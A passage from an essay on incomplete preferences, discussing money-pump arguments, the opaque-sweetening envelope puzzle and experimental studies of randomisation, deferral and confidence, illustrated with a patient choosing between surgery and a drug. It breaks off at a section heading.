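The traveller could make it a rule never to choose an option that ranks below one they have already turned down. They turned down scuba diving with $50 when they put the money with the safari, so they must take the safari on Tuesday. The rule also protects the patient, who would not take plain Surgery after giving up improved Surgery, or the worse Drug at the fourth of Gustafsson's offers after refusing Drug at the third. A patient who knows this has no reason to accept the first offer.

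*There are no coherence theorems*, an essay on whether advanced AI systems would have complete preferences, argues that money pumps depend on substantive and possibly false assumptions. It disputes the assumption that these systems would not follow a rule of this kind.

Gustafsson considers six ways of sticking to a plan and rejects them all. Most require people to choose against their present preferences, change those preferences, or lose the ability to do otherwise. The exception is what he calls the Conservative Approach, which he finds in the work of Wlodek Rabinowicz. On this approach, a person follows a plan unless they prefer to depart from it. Gustafsson accepts that his argument for completeness would fail if rationality required people to follow plans in this way. But he sees nothing irrational in a patient who departs from the plan at the fourth offer and takes the worse Drug.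 The better Drug is no longer available, and he compares worrying about it to worrying about money already spent.

The comparison is weaker than it looks. A patient who lets an earlier choice settle a gap in their preferences gives up nothing they prefer, unlike someone who misses a better evening by sitting through a dull film because they paid for the ticket. Even if ignoring the rule is not irrational at the fourth offer, following it seems reasonable, and a patient who expects to follow it can safely refuse the earlier offers. Gustafsson can answer this only by insisting on separability, and the patient's case is a good reason to doubt it.

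A patient can follow the rule and still have incomplete preferences, although this can be hard to see within one series of offers. After swapping improved Surgery for Drug, the patient refuses plain Surgery, just as someone who ranked Drug first would. But if improved Surgery had never been on offer, the same patient might have swapped Drug for plain Surgery. No single ranking of the treatments accounts for both decisions. The patient would have a complete preference only if they decided in advance how to settle every gap and always settled it that way.

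One could still find a ranking by describing the options more finely, so that "plain Surgery after turning down improved Surgery" counts as a separate treatment. But if one could redescribe options without limit, any sequence of choices would look rational, as Gustafsson himself says. The completeness axiom would then require almost nothing.

The rule needs a limit on how far back it applies. It would be odd to refuse plain Surgery today because one turned down a better operation twenty years ago at a hospital that has since closed. The rule's defenders have to explain which earlier choices belong to the same decision, and this may be difficult when an illness lasts for years.

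### Two sealed envelopes

Incomplete preferences also cause problems in a single choice. *Take the sugar* (Hare, 2010) describes a puzzle known as opaque sweetening, with two boxes, two prizes and a dollar. In a medical version, a hospital tosses a coin to decide which of two sealed envelopes contains Surgery and which contains Drug. It then adds a bonus to the right-hand envelope that raises the independence score of the treatment inside by 0.2. The patient must choose an envelope without knowing which treatment it contains.

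| Coin | Left envelope | Right envelope |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | Drug | Improved Surgery |
| Tails | Surgery | Improved Drug |

If the patient judges the envelopes by their chances, they must take the right one. Both envelopes give an even chance of each treatment, but the right one contains the improved version of each. Its expected utility is 6.02 against 5.90 at w = 0.4, and 6.18 against 6.10 at w = 0.6. But the patient could also consider heads and tails separately. They cannot rank Drug against improved Surgery after heads, or Surgery against improved Drug after tails. They know before choosing that they would have no preference if they opened both envelopes, so it seems they may take either.

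Hare gave arguments for both answers but leaned towards taking the bonus. He proposed a rule called prospectism, which resembles Levi's test of admissibility. It permits an option exactly when that option is best under some coherent way of completing the person's preferences. The left envelope is not best at any w in the patient's range, so prospectism does not permit choosing it.

Bales and colleagues defend the opposite answer. They hold that an option is permissible if its result is no worse than the alternative's however the world turns out. Hare had compared the puzzle to a choice between a single envelope with the bonus and the same envelope without it, where the chances are the same as before and the patient obviously has to take the bonus. Bales and colleagues reply that this case is importantly different because the bonus gives a better result whether the coin lands heads or tails.

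They also object that prospectism requires taking the bonus from the two envelopes only if the odds are exactly even. That overstates the problem for this patient. The right envelope is better at every weight as long as the chance that it contains Surgery is between about 43 and 60 per cent. But if the hospital rolls a die and puts Surgery in it only on a six, prospectism permits either envelope.

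Hare also argued that the bonus is a reason to take the right-hand box, while there is no reason to take the left. Bales and colleagues answer with a story about a charity that tosses a coin to decide which of two boxes gets a voucher for suits and which gets a voucher for casual clothes. The right-hand box also gets a dollar. If the coin lands heads, the casual voucher goes in the left-hand box and the charity adds a suit to both boxes. Counted item by item, the boxes differ only by the dollar. But after heads the left-hand box holds a suit and the casual voucher, a combination worth far more to the recipient than any other on offer. This refutes the item-by-item argument but not judging the boxes by their chances, because here the boxes offer different combinations.

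In *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, Francis and Gustafsson (2025) defend taking the bonus. They point out that people cannot always adopt the attitudes they would have with full information. For example, someone choosing between a bonus if a coin lands heads and the same bonus if it lands tails knows they will prefer one once the coin lands, but should be indifferent beforehand.

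Francis and Gustafsson's positive argument begins with prizes that anyone can rank. It should not matter to you whether heads brings an apple and tails brings poison, or the other way round, and the same is true of an orange and poison. They prove that it then cannot matter which side of the coin brings the apple and which the orange. The proof assumes transitivity and the sure-thing principle, which lets a person comparing two gambles ignore any case in which both give the same result. If it does not matter to the patient which treatment goes with heads, they can imagine swapping the left envelope's two results. The right envelope would then contain the same treatment as the left, plus the bonus, whichever way the coin lands.

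The case for taking the bonus is stronger, because on average the patient loses nothing they care about by taking it. Average longevity is 6.5 in both envelopes, and average independence is 5.7 in the right one and 5.5 in the left. The patient still cannot rank Surgery against Drug, so a person can favour taking the bonus without accepting completeness.

No rule is generally accepted. Peterson (2015), in *Prospectism and the weak money pump argument*, objects that Hare's rule leaves people open to exploitation. It permits each of the patient's original swaps when they are considered separately, since Drug is better than improved Surgery at w = 0.4 and plain Surgery is better than Drug at w = 0.6. *Ensemble prospectism* (2017) refines the rule to answer this objection. *Hard Choices Made Harder* presents a further impossibility result, that no decision theory for people with such gaps can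 satisfy all of a handful of individually plausible constraints.

### Whether to press for an answer

If rationality requires a complete ranking, a doctor who presses the patient for one is helping to correct a mistake. But Gustafsson's argument does not show which treatment should come first. Settling on any w from 0.4 to 0.6 would protect the patient equally well, so the doctor would still have to avoid supplying the answer. If gaps in the ranking are permissible, pressing the patient may create a preference, and a doctor who follows it is responding partly to the effect of their own question.

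The two views also lead to different readings of the same answer, as Cailloux and Destercke explain. Suppose a patient picks Drug from the three original treatments. A doctor who assumes the patient has a complete ranking will conclude that the patient prefers Drug to the other two. A doctor who accepts that some treatments cannot be ranked can conclude only that the patient prefers neither of the others to Drug.

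The patient can avoid the loss without ranking Surgery and Drug, so a money pump is not a good enough reason to press them for a ranking. The doctor can instead tell the patient about later offers before the patient accepts the first one, and remind them of what they have already turned down. Once the improved operation is available, the doctor can stop offering the plain one.

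## Repeated choices, randomising and interval answers

A patient who picks Surgery on Monday and Drug on Tuesday may have made a mistake on one of those days, or may have no ranking of the two treatments. To try to tell these cases apart, some economists compare what a person picks from different sets of options. Others change the question by warning people that it will come up again, offering to toss a coin for them, or letting them answer with a range instead of a single number.

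### What choice frequencies can rule out

Ok and Tserenjigmid test three explanations for choices that vary. The person may be indifferent between the options, unable to rank them, or experimenting, meaning they know what they like best but occasionally try something else.

The tests for indifference and indecision adapt Eliaz and Ok's comparison of menus. They count an option as acceptable if the person ever picks it. A patient who stops picking plain Surgery once improved Surgery is available, but still sometimes picks Drug, may be undecided but cannot be indifferent. Under both explanations, if the patient sometimes picks an option from a menu, they must still sometimes pick it after other options are removed.

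The test for experimentation uses how often a person picks each option. The option picked most often must be among the best on the menu, and worse options must not be picked more often than better ones. Two options picked equally often must therefore be tied. A patient who chooses Drug and Surgery equally often, whichever version of Surgery is offered, but always takes the improved version over the plain one, fails this test because both versions tie with Drug but not with each other.

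Noisy choices pass these tests too easily. Anyone who picks every option from every menu at least once passes the test for indifference, even if they take Surgery 99 times out of 100. Ok and Tserenjigmid think it more plausible that such a person prefers Surgery and occasionally chooses something else by mistake. They also prove that anyone whose choices follow a fixed utility function with additive noise passes the test for indecision, despite having a complete ranking. They set aside deliberate randomisation, in which people knowingly let chance pick, but later experiments suggest that it is common.

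### The same question three times in a row

Someone with a settled preference has little reason to vary their answer to a question they know will be asked three times in a row. Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, tested this with 80 students in Los Angeles, who chose between pairs of lotteries. In one part of the experiment, the same questions came up several times, far apart and without warning. In a later part, the students answered each question three times in a row and knew this in advance. Only one randomly chosen answer from these two parts counted for payment, so the students could not assemble a portfolio of different lotteries.

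Ninety per cent of the students changed their answer to at least one question when the repetitions were far apart, and 71 per cent did when the repetitions were consecutive and announced. Nearly all the switching occurred in four hard questions, where neither lottery was clearly better. In one of these, students chose between a lottery with equal chances of paying $0.50 or $4.50 and one that paid between $1.60 and $2.80. In most noise models, errors depend on the gap in expected utility between the options, but this gap explained little of the switching once Agranov and Ortoleva controlled for whether a question was hard.

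The students did not seem to reconsider a question each time it was repeated. In the consecutive part, they took a median of 7 seconds to answer a hard question the first time and 2 seconds for each repetition, about as long as it takes to move the mouse. Afterwards, 79 per cent of those who had switched in this part said they had done so on purpose, mostly to hedge or diversify. Only one reported being indifferent. In follow-up experiments, 13 of 26 students switched when the stakes were ten times higher, 16 of 47 switched between payments at different dates, and 24 of 57 switched between ways of sharing money with others.

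These results are evidence against noise as the explanation only if whatever makes a person's utility vary, such as mood or information, stays the same for a few seconds. Agranov and Ortoleva acknowledge that a random utility model with a new shock for every answer could fit the switching. But that model could not explain why 29 per cent of the students paid five cents at least once to have a computer toss a coin between the lotteries. Someone who follows expected utility at the moment of choice would do better to take whichever lottery they liked more just then.

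### Why somebody with a complete ranking might toss a coin

A person who deliberately randomises may still be able to rank the options, because some complete preferences favour hedging. For example, a cautious patient might consider every weight on longevity from 0.4 to 0.6 and judge each treatment by its lowest utility in that range.

| Option | Utility if w = 0.4 | Utility if w = 0.6 | Lowest utility |
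|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery | 5.60 | 6.40 | 5.60 |
| Drug | 6.20 | 5.80 | 5.80 |
| Even chance of each | 5.90 | 6.10 | 5.90 |
| One chance in three of Surgery, otherwise Drug | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

Each option has a single score, so this patient can rank them all, and they still prefer both gambles to either treatment. This violates the independence condition, which implies that mixing Drug with something worse can never improve on Drug. Agranov and Ortoleva explain their results with a similar model for money, in which a person has several utility functions. For each function, some certain sum is exactly as good as the lottery, and the person values the lottery at the lowest of these sums.

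A patient who cannot rank Surgery and Drug, by contrast, cannot rank an even toss against Surgery either, because the toss is worse than Surgery at w = 0.6 and better at w = 0.4. They might use a coin to get the decision over with, but they have no reason to pay for it. Refusing to pay anything is therefore evidence against hedging. Paying a small fee is weaker evidence for hedging, because this patient might pay it too, since the toss with the fee is still neither better nor worse than Surgery for them.

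### Over what range do people randomise?

Economists could ignore randomising if people did it only when two options were almost tied. To measure how far it extends, Agranov and Ortoleva, in *Ranges of Randomization*, gave students lists of choices. In one list, every row offered an even chance of $20 or nothing against a sure sum, which rose from row to row. Students could take either option or set the probability of getting each, in steps of 10 percentage points. Under expected utility theory, randomising makes sense in at most one row, where the two options tie.

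Of the 148 students in the analysis, 79 per cent randomised over a range of rows in at least one of three such lists, and 55 per cent did so in all three. In the list just described, those who randomised did so, on average, for sums from $5.30 to $11.90. When the same students had to choose one option in each row, they usually switched near the middle of their range. A researcher who asked only this standard question would have recorded one value for the lottery and seen no sign of doubt.

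Noise near a tie is unlikely to explain such wide ranges. The students' chosen odds also tended to move steadily in one direction down the list, whereas independent errors would have made them jump about. Some of what researchers usually discard as noise may be randomising. Of the 51 students who switched back and forth at least once in the standard lists, 45 also gave a range when they could.

Agranov and Ortoleva accept that either hedging or incomplete preferences could produce these ranges, and that the two are hard to separate because a person might complete an incomplete preference by being cautious. But their earlier model of caution fits this experiment poorly. It predicts that people never prefer to mix a lottery with a certain sum, yet most of the students did mix them. The model also links randomising to a strong attraction to certainty. In the earlier experiment there was a weak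 link of this kind between randomising and violations of expected utility, but in this one the students most attracted to certainty randomised less.

Other experiments study choices where the odds are uncertain. Cettolin and Riedl (2015), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, had students in Maastricht choose between two urns of red and black balls, with a prize of €15 for drawing their chosen colour. They made this choice in 21 rows. One urn held a known mixture, which changed by five balls from one row to the next. The other held an unknown mixture, which stayed the same. Students could also tick "I am indifferent between the two urns", and the urn was then picked at random. A change of five balls should break any tie, so someone who assigns the unknown urn a single value should tick this option at most once.

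After excluding students who had chosen a plainly worse option, Cettolin and Riedl had 35 left, and 48 per cent of them chose to randomise at least twice. In a second experiment, a guaranteed €7.50 replaced the unknown urn, and only 10 per cent did so. Carelessness would presumably have affected both experiments, so it probably doesn't explain the difference. A third experiment raised the prize for the unknown urn to €20. Suppose a student thinks the chance of winning from this urn is between 33 and 47 per cent. With equal prizes, they should be undecided when the known urn offers a 35 to 45 per cent chance. The higher prize makes the unknown urn more attractive, so the undecided range should move to higher known odds, as it did in the experiment.

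The second experiment's results are hard to reconcile with the wide ranges that Agranov and Ortoleva found, since both studies offered lotteries against certain sums. The wording may matter, because a student who cannot rank two options may be happy to set the odds of a gamble but reluctant to say they are indifferent, which is different from being unable to rank them. Cettolin and Riedl chose the phrase because it was neutral, but it may have hidden some indecision.

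The published version, *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (2019), reports that about half the participants behaved as a variant of Bewley's theory of incomplete preferences predicts. Some general theories of aversion to unknown odds could also explain repeated randomising, because they allow a person to hedge between the urns. According to Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill's *Difficult Decisions* (2025), the published study therefore measured what participants would pay to randomise and took a refusal to pay as a sign of incompleteness. Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill then designed a test that does not depend on payment.

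### Bets on shapes

Halevy and colleagues showed 218 students in Toronto pairs of shapes and offered 30 Canadian dollars for a correct bet on which was larger. Everybody presumably wanted the money, so any difficulty in ranking the bets came from doubt about the shapes. For each bet, students stated the known chance of winning the prize that they considered equally good, and they could answer with a range. The computer then drew a chance at random. If it was above the range, the student got that chance of the prize. If it was below, they kept the bet, and if it was inside, a coin toss decided which of the two they got. The students also chose directly between the two bets, again with the option of randomising.

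Suppose a student answers "45 to 55 per cent" for both bets. At 55 per cent, they have chosen a coin toss between the left-hand bet and a 55 per cent chance of the prize, when they could simply have taken the 55 per cent chance. If their preferences are complete, the toss must be at least as good to them as that chance. The same is true of a toss between the right-hand bet and a 55 per cent chance. Anyone who likes hedging should find an even mixture of these two tosses at least as good as well. But exactly one of the bets must win, so the mixture gives a chance of

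½ × 50% + ½ × 55% = 52.5%,

and nobody who wants the prize prefers this to 55 per cent. No complete preference that favours hedging can produce these answers. A student who cannot rank the options avoids the contradiction, because choosing a toss does not commit them to thinking it at least as good.

In 53 per cent of rounds, students answered as if they had definite probabilities in mind. In 41 per cent they gave at least one range, and no complete preference of the hedging kind could explain 43 per cent of those rounds. Halevy and colleagues also sorted the rounds in which students randomised directly between the two bets. Indifference could explain 32 per cent of these and hedging another 38 per cent. They attribute the remaining 30 per cent to incomplete preferences, and regard this as a minimum because some choices that hedging could explain may have come from indecision.

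The students saw a pair of squares and a pair of rectangles with nearly the same areas. They had to judge one length in each shape to compare the squares, and two lengths in each to compare the rectangles.

| | Squares | Rectangles |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on the larger shape | 58% | 55% |
| Valued both bets at exactly 50% | 50% | 18% |
| Gave at least one range | 32% | 54% |
| Gave answers that no hedging preference fits | 19% | 28% |

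Students were about equally good at picking the larger square and the larger rectangle, so a record of right and wrong bets would have suggested the same uncertainty about both pairs. But many treated the bets on the squares as a tie, and more students were unable to say what the bets were worth with the rectangles than with the squares. This resembles the patient's difficulty in weighing longevity against independence, though the question about the rectangles does have a right answer.

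The method assumes that students treat each decision separately, without considering how their answers combine over all the chances the computer might draw. Someone who did combine them would never give a range, so this assumption probably makes the estimate of incompleteness too low. The method also assumes that preferences satisfy a weak form of transitivity and that hedging is the only reason a person with complete preferences would randomise.

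Halevy and colleagues suggest that Bewley's theory describes the ranges better than the common theories of hedging, if undecided people randomise instead of keeping what they have. A student who puts the chance that the left shape is larger at 40 to 70 per cent should give 30 to 60 per cent for the right, so the four bounds should average 50 per cent. In 51 per cent of the rounds with a range, the average was within one percentage point of 50. This evidence is suggestive at best, because a student who centred both ranges on 50 per cent out of habit would produce the same average. Halevy and colleagues also warn that they did not design the experiment to test a particular theory of incomplete preferences.

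### Randomising when one option is plainly better

People also randomise when there is nothing to hedge and the options are easy to rank. In *Stable Randomization*, Agranov, Healy and Nielsen had 84 students make the same choice twenty times on one screen, with one of the twenty answers counting for payment. In some questions one bet was obviously better, so students should have chosen it all twenty times. For example, one bet offered a 75 per cent chance of $25 and a 25 per cent chance of $5, and the other offered the same prizes with the odds reversed. Yet nearly 70 per cent of students mixed their answers in at least one question of this kind, meaning they gave the same answer fewer than 18 times.

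The experiment also included choices between a risky bet and a certain sum, and two kinds of game against other people. 52 per cent of the students mixed in all four settings and 17 per cent in none, so the tendency to mix seems to depend on the person at least as much as on the question. A mistaken belief that luck evens out does not explain it, because a new group of students mixed just as much when a single draw determined the outcome of all twenty bets. People also mixed no less in an online version whose instructions strongly hinted that the researchers wanted them not to.

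Taking the choices one at a time did help. In another session, students learned after each answer whether it was the one that counted, and went on only if it was not. The share who mixed when one bet was plainly better fell to about 40 per cent, and stayed there when students went back to making all twenty choices together. When students faced each question only once, they almost always took the better bet. Mixing between a risky bet and a certain sum did not fall.

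Some randomising is therefore a mistake that people can unlearn. This weakens any argument that treats randomising alone as a sign of incomplete preferences, including the argument that attributes the last 30 per cent of rounds in the shapes experiment to incompleteness. But that figure falls only to 26 per cent among students who correctly answered the easy rounds that Halevy and colleagues included as a check. And in the experiment with three consecutive repetitions, none of the students switched when one lottery paid more whatever happened. The best evidence of hedging or indecision comes from people who randomise only when the questions are hard.

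### Who should get the kidney?

Most of these experiments used small sums of money, but Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people online which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants answered 60 questions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the questions came up in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of the facts rearranged so that people were less likely to notice the repeats. After excluding those who answered fewer than half the questions, Boerstler and colleagues analysed the answers of 19 people in one study and 52 in another.

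When nearly everyone agreed on who should get the kidney, individuals repeated their own answer about 99 per cent of the time. In controversial cases, Boerstler and colleagues report that around 10 to 18 per cent of answers changed. In the larger study, people departed from their own more usual answer 12 to 14 per cent of the time in the three controversial cases, and only 5 of the 52 gave the same answer every time to all six repeated questions. Slips of the finger cannot explain much of this, because the larger study asked people to confirm each choice and they went back to change it less than 2 per cent of the time.

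Pooled answers can be misleading, as one controversial case shows. Participants chose between two patients. One would gain 10 years of life and had one elderly dependant, while the other would gain 20 years and had none. The patients also differed in weight, working hours and time on the waiting list. The pooled answers split 53 to 47, close to what random choice would produce, but the average participant gave their own usual answer 86 per cent of the time. Most of the split came from disagreement between participants, and fitting a noise model to the pooled answers would wrongly attribute this disagreement to individual wavering.

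People changed their answers more in cases that seemed difficult for them. Boerstler and colleagues inferred difficulty from a logit model fitted to each person's answers, rather than asking how difficult a case felt. They used the model to give both patients a priority score, and treated a case as difficult if the scores were close. Across the controversial cases, the correlation between the gap in scores and the stability of the answers was 0.43. This is partly circular, because the answers used to fit the scores included the repeated ones, and switching between two patients brings their scores closer together. Response times provide separate support, as answers that departed from a person's usual choice took 11 to 14 seconds on average, compared with 9 to 10 for the rest.

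Both views can explain this pattern. People who have a complete ranking but choose with some noise should make the most errors when the scores are close, and people who cannot rank some patients should also waver most when neither patient is clearly ahead. Since the repetitions were hidden, the study resembles the part of Agranov and Ortoleva's first experiment that could not separate the two views. Developers have begun to use people's answers to such questions to build software that helps allocate organs, and they usually ask each question only once. Boerstler and colleagues recommend repeating the questions on different days when the stakes are high, and this advice holds under either view.

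### Asking people how sure they are

A doctor can't easily ask a patient the same question ten times, but can ask how confident they are in their answer. Arts, Ong and Qiu (2024), in *Measuring decision confidence*, compared asking about confidence with letting people randomise. Participants chose between an even chance of €9 or €1 and guaranteed sums from €0 to €10. They said how confident they were in each choice, and separately set the odds of receiving each option. In one of the two experiments, these tasks were at least a week apart and randomising carried a cost, to discourage people from repeating their answers.

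The odds people set matched their stated confidence closely, with a typical correlation of 0.86 to 0.89. A high correlation is partly to be expected, because both measures have to move from one extreme to the other as the alternative rises from nothing to €10. Better evidence of a link comes from changing how hard the choice was. When Arts and colleagues replaced the lottery with one that had four prizes and the same average, people felt less confident and randomised over a wider range of sums. Practising with the lottery first and seeing how it paid out raised confidence and narrowed the range. At least some of the range therefore came from unfamiliarity with the lottery.

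Low confidence also predicts answers that err towards the middle of the scale. The economists Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber found this in experiments on risk, beliefs and forecasts, where less confident people also responded less to changes in the facts. They use the term cognitive uncertainty for people's doubt about whether their answer reflects what an option is really worth to them, and measure it by asking how certain people are, from 0 to 100 per cent, that their true valuation lies in the narrow interval their choices imply. If the same holds for medical choices, a patient who says "about equal" with little confidence may have a stronger preference than the answer suggests.

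Confidence does not always show how well someone will choose. In *Measuring Choice Difficulty*, Chambers, Masatlioglu and colleagues (2026) prove that three common signs of difficulty can disagree: how much a person's choices vary, how confident they are of having picked the better option, and how much utility they can expect from their choice. This is true even for a perfectly rational person who learns about the options before choosing.

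Suppose that, given the wrong treatment, four patients in five would lose 1 unit of utility and the fifth would lose 10, and nobody knows in advance which kind a given patient is. One medical test always identifies the right treatment for patients who would lose 1 unit, but is no better than a coin toss for those who would lose 10. A second test does the reverse.

| | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
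| Chance of choosing the right treatment | 90% | 60% |
| Expected loss from choosing wrongly | 1.0 | 0.4 |

Patients who rely on the first test will be more confident and, on average, more consistent, but will lose more than twice as much utility. Chambers and colleagues show that this cannot happen when people gain only by being right and every correct answer is worth the same, as in bets on which of two shapes is larger. Treatment choices don't meet these conditions, so a doctor who asks about the patient's confidence also needs to ask how much worse the other treatment might be.

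## Letting people decline to choose

A doctor who wants to know whether a patient can rank Surgery and Drug could let the patient answer "I don't know". But it is hard to give people a reason to say this when, and only when, it is true. In the 1980s Cohen, Jaffray and Said offered this answer in choices between lotteries and sums of money, and about 10 per cent of participants were undecided. The experimenter then chose for them, which may have discouraged people who cared about the result from giving this answer. In 2015 Cubitt, Navarro-Martinez and Starmer let people mark the rows of a list where they were unsure, and 87 per cent did so. These participants also had to name the sum at which they would switch, and only this affected their payment, so they could exaggerate their doubts without losing money.

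### Payment by estimate

Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, tried to make an honest "I don't know" useful to the person who gives it. Their 639 online participants ranked gambles on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb three days later. They compared each of two reference gambles with 25 gambles. One reference gamble paid $11 for a verb and $9 otherwise, and the other paid $2 for a verb and $14 otherwise. Participants could rank either gamble higher, rank the two exactly the same, or say they didn't know how they ranked them. In a separate part of the experiment, they had to pick a gamble in each of the same 50 comparisons.

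In the free part, Nielsen and Rigotti used each participant's answers to estimate what that person liked. They then gave the participant the gamble that the estimate predicted they would choose in a question they had never seen, instead of paying out one of their actual choices. They left every "I don't know" out of the estimate, and told participants so. Guessing could therefore distort the estimate, and skipping an easy comparison would make it less precise.

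In one version, the estimate was a single number r for how much the participant disliked risk, with utility x^(1 − r)/(1 − r) for a prize of x dollars. The unseen question was a choice between a gamble paying $14 or $2 and a safer one paying $9 or $5, each with the smaller prize for a verb. If a participant thought a verb had a one in three chance, the riskier gamble had the higher expected utility when r was below about 1, and the safer one did when r was above it, so a few careless guesses could change what they received. The other version used no formula. Whenever a participant preferred a gamble to the reference gamble, Nielsen and Rigotti added one that paid even more, verb or not, to a set from which they might later pay that participant.

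Neither scheme guarantees that participants do best by answering honestly. In the version without a formula, a participant who believed that the set started out full of excellent gambles would have done better not to report gaps. Yet people reported gaps in 2.6 per cent of comparisons under one scheme and 2.7 per cent under the other, so few seem to have been answering strategically, and only 27 per cent clicked to read the details. When Nielsen and Rigotti showed a full explanation of the formula to 166 new people, 31 per cent reported a gap, compared with 41 per cent of those who could choose whether to read it. That difference may be due to chance, or the details may have discouraged some people from reporting gaps.

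In the main sample, 39 per cent of participants reported at least one gap, but gaps made up only about 3 per cent of all responses. Participants who reported any gaps averaged 3.3 in 50 comparisons. Most people therefore could, or thought they could, rank nearly all of these gambles.

Participants do not seem to have answered "I don't know" out of laziness, since these answers took 10.5 seconds on average, compared with 8.8 for a strict ranking. They also seem to have distinguished being unable to rank two gambles from ranking them as equal. When the two gambles were identical, 93 per cent called them equal and fewer than 1 per cent said they didn't know. The gambles they could not rank also differed more from the reference gamble than those they ranked as equal to it. The patient has the same kind of difficulty, since Surgery and Drug differ greatly in both longevity and independence.

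In a further test with 200 people, Nielsen and Rigotti made some of the gambles more complex by writing the payoffs as long sums, and replaced some amounts with symbols whose values they kept secret. 76 per cent of participants reported a gap at least once, which shows that people will report one when they have reason to. The result is weaker evidence that complexity creates gaps in preference, because which gamble paid more depended on the hidden amounts. Someone who cannot say whether $14 or an unknown amount is better may still have complete preferences over money.

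### Unsure of the odds, or of what one wants?

Like the patient's gap, a gap in someone's preferences between two gambles could come from imprecise beliefs about the odds or from imprecise tastes. Here, having imprecise tastes means being unsure how much risk to accept for a higher average payout.

Nielsen and Rigotti asked participants how likely a verb was and whether they were certain of their answer. Just under half were uncertain. Of these, 43 per cent had reported a gap, but so had 36 per cent of those who were certain, and people with wider ranges of belief were no more likely to report gaps. Nielsen and Rigotti then repeated the experiment with about 300 new people and told them the exact odds. The share who were unsure of the odds fell from 47 to 11 per cent, while the share who reported a gap fell only from 39 to 37 per cent.

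Doubt about the odds mattered slightly in one comparison. Among people who put the chance near a half, those who were unsure of it reported gaps 3 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for those who knew it. The rest of the evidence suggests that the gaps come from people's tastes, though only by elimination. When people know the odds, the remaining gaps may come from an unsettled attitude to risk or from the effort of working out what a gamble is worth.

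The result also differs from that of Cettolin and Riedl, whose participants randomised much more when one urn had an unknown mixture of balls. The dictionary may have been less of an unknown than the urn, because Nielsen and Rigotti had shown participants a month of earlier words, a third of which were verbs.

### Counting reversals as hidden gaps

Participants' forced choices contradicted 14 per cent of the strict rankings they gave in the free part, and 95 per cent of participants contradicted themselves this way at least once. Nielsen and Rigotti suggest that these reversals reveal gaps in people's preferences that they are unaware of. On that interpretation, 98 per cent of participants have incomplete preferences.

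We can conclude little from the 95 per cent figure alone, because each person gave about 45 strict rankings that a forced choice could contradict. Somebody with a complete ranking who made a mistake on one answer in twenty would have a 90 per cent chance of contradicting at least one of them. Mistakes do seem to have been common. When one gamble paid more than another whatever the word, participants ranked it higher only 89 per cent of the time.

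Nielsen and Rigotti's better argument is that the comparisons in which some people reported gaps in their preferences were largely the same ones in which other people reversed themselves, with correlations of 0.80 and 0.83. This suggests that difficulty causes both. But if reversals are noise, they should also be more common when a comparison is hard, so the correlations cannot show that a person who reversed a ranking had no ranking. Counting every reversal as a hidden gap assumes that people with complete preferences do not make mistakes.

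Forcing people to choose also produced more violations of transitivity. Violations made up 4.0 per cent of forced choices, compared with 1.7 per cent of strict rankings in the free part, or 3.3 per cent once violations involving ties were included. Nielsen and Rigotti say that gaps and ties can explain about a third of the violations under forced choice. Of these violations, 29 per cent involved a comparison that the participant called a tie or a gap when free to do so, but so did 22 per cent of the choices that respected transitivity. If ties and gaps had led to violations no more often than other comparisons did, there would have been only about 9 per cent fewer violations.

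Cycles can also be explained without a gap. In *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice*, Akgün and Gerasimou (2026) found that two kinds of model together accounted for nearly all the people they studied whose choices did not fit a single ranking. In one, the person uses a shortlist, like the patient who compares longevity first. In the other, the person has a complete ranking but does not notice every option on the menu. However, it is hard to tell which specific model explains a person's choices. For a simple cycle among three options, with one of them chosen from the full menu, Akgün and Gerasimou list 12 shortlisting explanations and 17 based on limited attention.

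### Paying to put off the choice

People who find a choice difficult often postpone it, and some experiments charge them for doing so. *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues, 2022) describes an early version by Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006). Participants could immediately choose either a slightly improved lottery or a slightly improved sum of money, or they could keep both unimproved options and decide a week later. Someone who was indifferent would take an improvement immediately, so the question includes the small-improvement test. *Identifying Choice Correspondences* (Bouacida, 2021) reports that a significant proportion of people preferred to wait.

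However, people may wait for reasons other than being unable to rank the options. As Kreps showed, a person who expects to know their own tastes better next week has good reason to keep both options open. The design also misses people who cannot rank the options and dread having to choose, because they would rather commit now.

Costa-Gomes and colleagues had 282 people at a laboratory in St Andrews choose from 26 menus of two to five real headsets. One group had to pick a headset every time, and the other could also answer "I'm not choosing now". At the end, each person made a final choice from one menu drawn by the computer, and one person in four won the headset they chose. Deferring cost these winners £1 in one experiment and 50p in another, and changing an earlier choice cost £4 or £6.

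In the free group, 35 per cent deferred at least once, and those who did typically deferred on about 12 menus. In the first experiment they could try the headsets before the final choice, so some may have been paying to learn more. But people deferred about as often in the second experiment, where they learned nothing new. The charges gave people another reason to defer. In the second experiment, anyone who saw more than a one-in-twelve chance of later paying £6 to switch would do better to defer for 50p, even if they had a complete ranking at every moment and only expected it to change.

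Indecision does not explain every deferral, so deferring cannot be a pure measure of it. In the first experiment, some menus had only one headset, which left nothing to compare, yet 58 people, more than a third of the free group, deferred on at least one of them. Costa-Gomes and colleagues excluded these people from the main analysis, but the conclusions also hold with them included.

Among those who remained, 71 per cent of the free group chose without any contradiction, compared with 57 per cent of the forced group. Part of this difference arises because people who skip menus have fewer opportunities to contradict themselves. To correct for this, Costa-Gomes and colleagues simulated people choosing at random from the same menus, and subtracted the share who were consistent by chance. This gave scores of 0.609 for the free group and 0.570 for the forced group, reducing the gap from 14 percentage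 points to about 4. In a separate experiment with lotteries, they found no significant overall difference between free and forced choosers.

Participants also filled in a questionnaire about how hard they generally find decisions. Among the most indecisive third, 78 per cent of free choosers and 47 per cent of forced choosers were fully consistent. Among the most decisive third, the figures were 72 and 70 per cent. This fits the view that forcing a choice mainly harms people who cannot rank the options. However, indecisive people also tend to defer more, so they benefit more from the automatic effect.

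The forced group became more consistent as the session went on, and excluding everyone's first five choices cut the difference between the groups from 14 to 8 points. Some of the early contradictions may therefore have come from people who had not yet worked out what they liked. Deferral did not become rarer over the session, nor did it become rarer with practice in Dohmen and Gerasimou's experiment.

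### Picking several options at once

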